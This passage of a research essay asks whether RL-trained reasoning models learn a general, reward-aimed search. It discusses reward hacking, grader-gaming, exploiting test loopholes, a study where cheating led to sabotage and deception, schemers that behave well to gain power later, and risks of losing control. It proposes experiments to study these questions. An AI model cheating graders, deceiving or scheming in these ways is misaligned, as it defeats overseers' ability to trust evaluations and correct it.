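The first objection is that "try, check, revise" is a trivial recipe, and the hard part is knowing how to check. Small models learned to search longer in Countdown, where checking is easy, but did so in multiplication only after they had learned checks suited to it. If so, the apparent general search is a collection of checking skills, and it should fail wherever the model lacks the one it needs. This objection is well supported for finding correct answers but weaker for finding acceptable ones, because a model can predict whether a grader would pass its result on any task, even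 if those predictions are often unreliable.

Even agents that generalise may not aim at reward. In an experiment that Højmark and colleagues cite, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run right, without seeking the coin or having any notion of a grader. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 training sequences, tested the agents in more than 250 new environments, and found that salient features were important in what the agents pursued. A reasoning model could similarly come to aim at passing tests or producing tidy proofs. Redwood Research, in *Fitness-Seekers*, treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do equally well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

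Developers can also redirect a model after capability training. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and OpenAI didn't release any of them. Samyani and Jozdien's result on GPT-OSS-20B shows that RL itself can strengthen honesty in new situations. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat without becoming broadly harmful. It also reviews an Anthropic study in which cheating did lead to sabotage and deception. Three measures helped in that study: preventing the cheating, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, where the training prompt permits the exploit so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with disobedience.

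Højmark and colleagues reply that safety training may only teach a reward-seeker what graders reward in one more situation. They cite an earlier study in which such training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders. This evidence is preliminary, but the worry is hard to dismiss because a model that had truly changed would get the same scores as one that had only updated its beliefs about what graders reward.

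Finally, a search procedure need not have a goal of its own. The depth-first solver for Countdown takes its target from the puzzle and searches the same way whether that target is 10 or 28. A model might likewise search for whatever the prompt or its beliefs supply and have no goal once the task is over, in which case its safety would depend on the target it was given. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that a reward-seeker pursues only the reward for its current actions, so separate copies have little reason to cooperate. It argues that such models are easier to defend against than schemers, which behave well in order to gain power later, but that there is still an enormous risk of losing control of reward-seekers that are far more capable than people.

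### Telling the two apart

A general searcher and a bundle of domain habits make different predictions in several experiments.

| Experiment | General searcher | Bundle of domain habits |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the model to check answers in a new field, but give it no practice at searching there | It starts to try, check and revise at once | It checks when asked but has to learn to search |
| Change its belief about the grader on a task that takes many attempts | The whole search moves to the new target | Style changes, but the search continues as before |
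| Close a familiar loophole and leave an unfamiliar one | It finds the new one more often with a larger token budget | Cheating stays rare at any budget |
| Train with equal compute on few or many environments | The grader gap grows with variety | Variety makes little difference |
| Disable the components that support search in one field | Search gets worse in other fields too | Other fields are barely affected |

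Existing results are relevant to some of these. The cheating GPT-OSS 120B became more sensitive to beliefs about the grader that were unrelated to its exploit, which is evidence for a general tendency. Two other results are evidence against one: most of Vaid's agents copied even cheats labelled as rejected, and the attention heads that recognise solutions in Countdown rely on a stated target, which most tasks lack.

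The experiment on beliefs and long searches would be the most informative, because it tests both halves of the argument together. Researchers could give two copies of a reasoning model opposite beliefs about what a grader accepts, then give both a problem where either kind of answer takes thousands of tokens to find. If the copies abandoned different candidates along the way, their beliefs would be affecting the search itself, whereas if they differed only in the answer they submitted, their beliefs would be affecting only the final choice.
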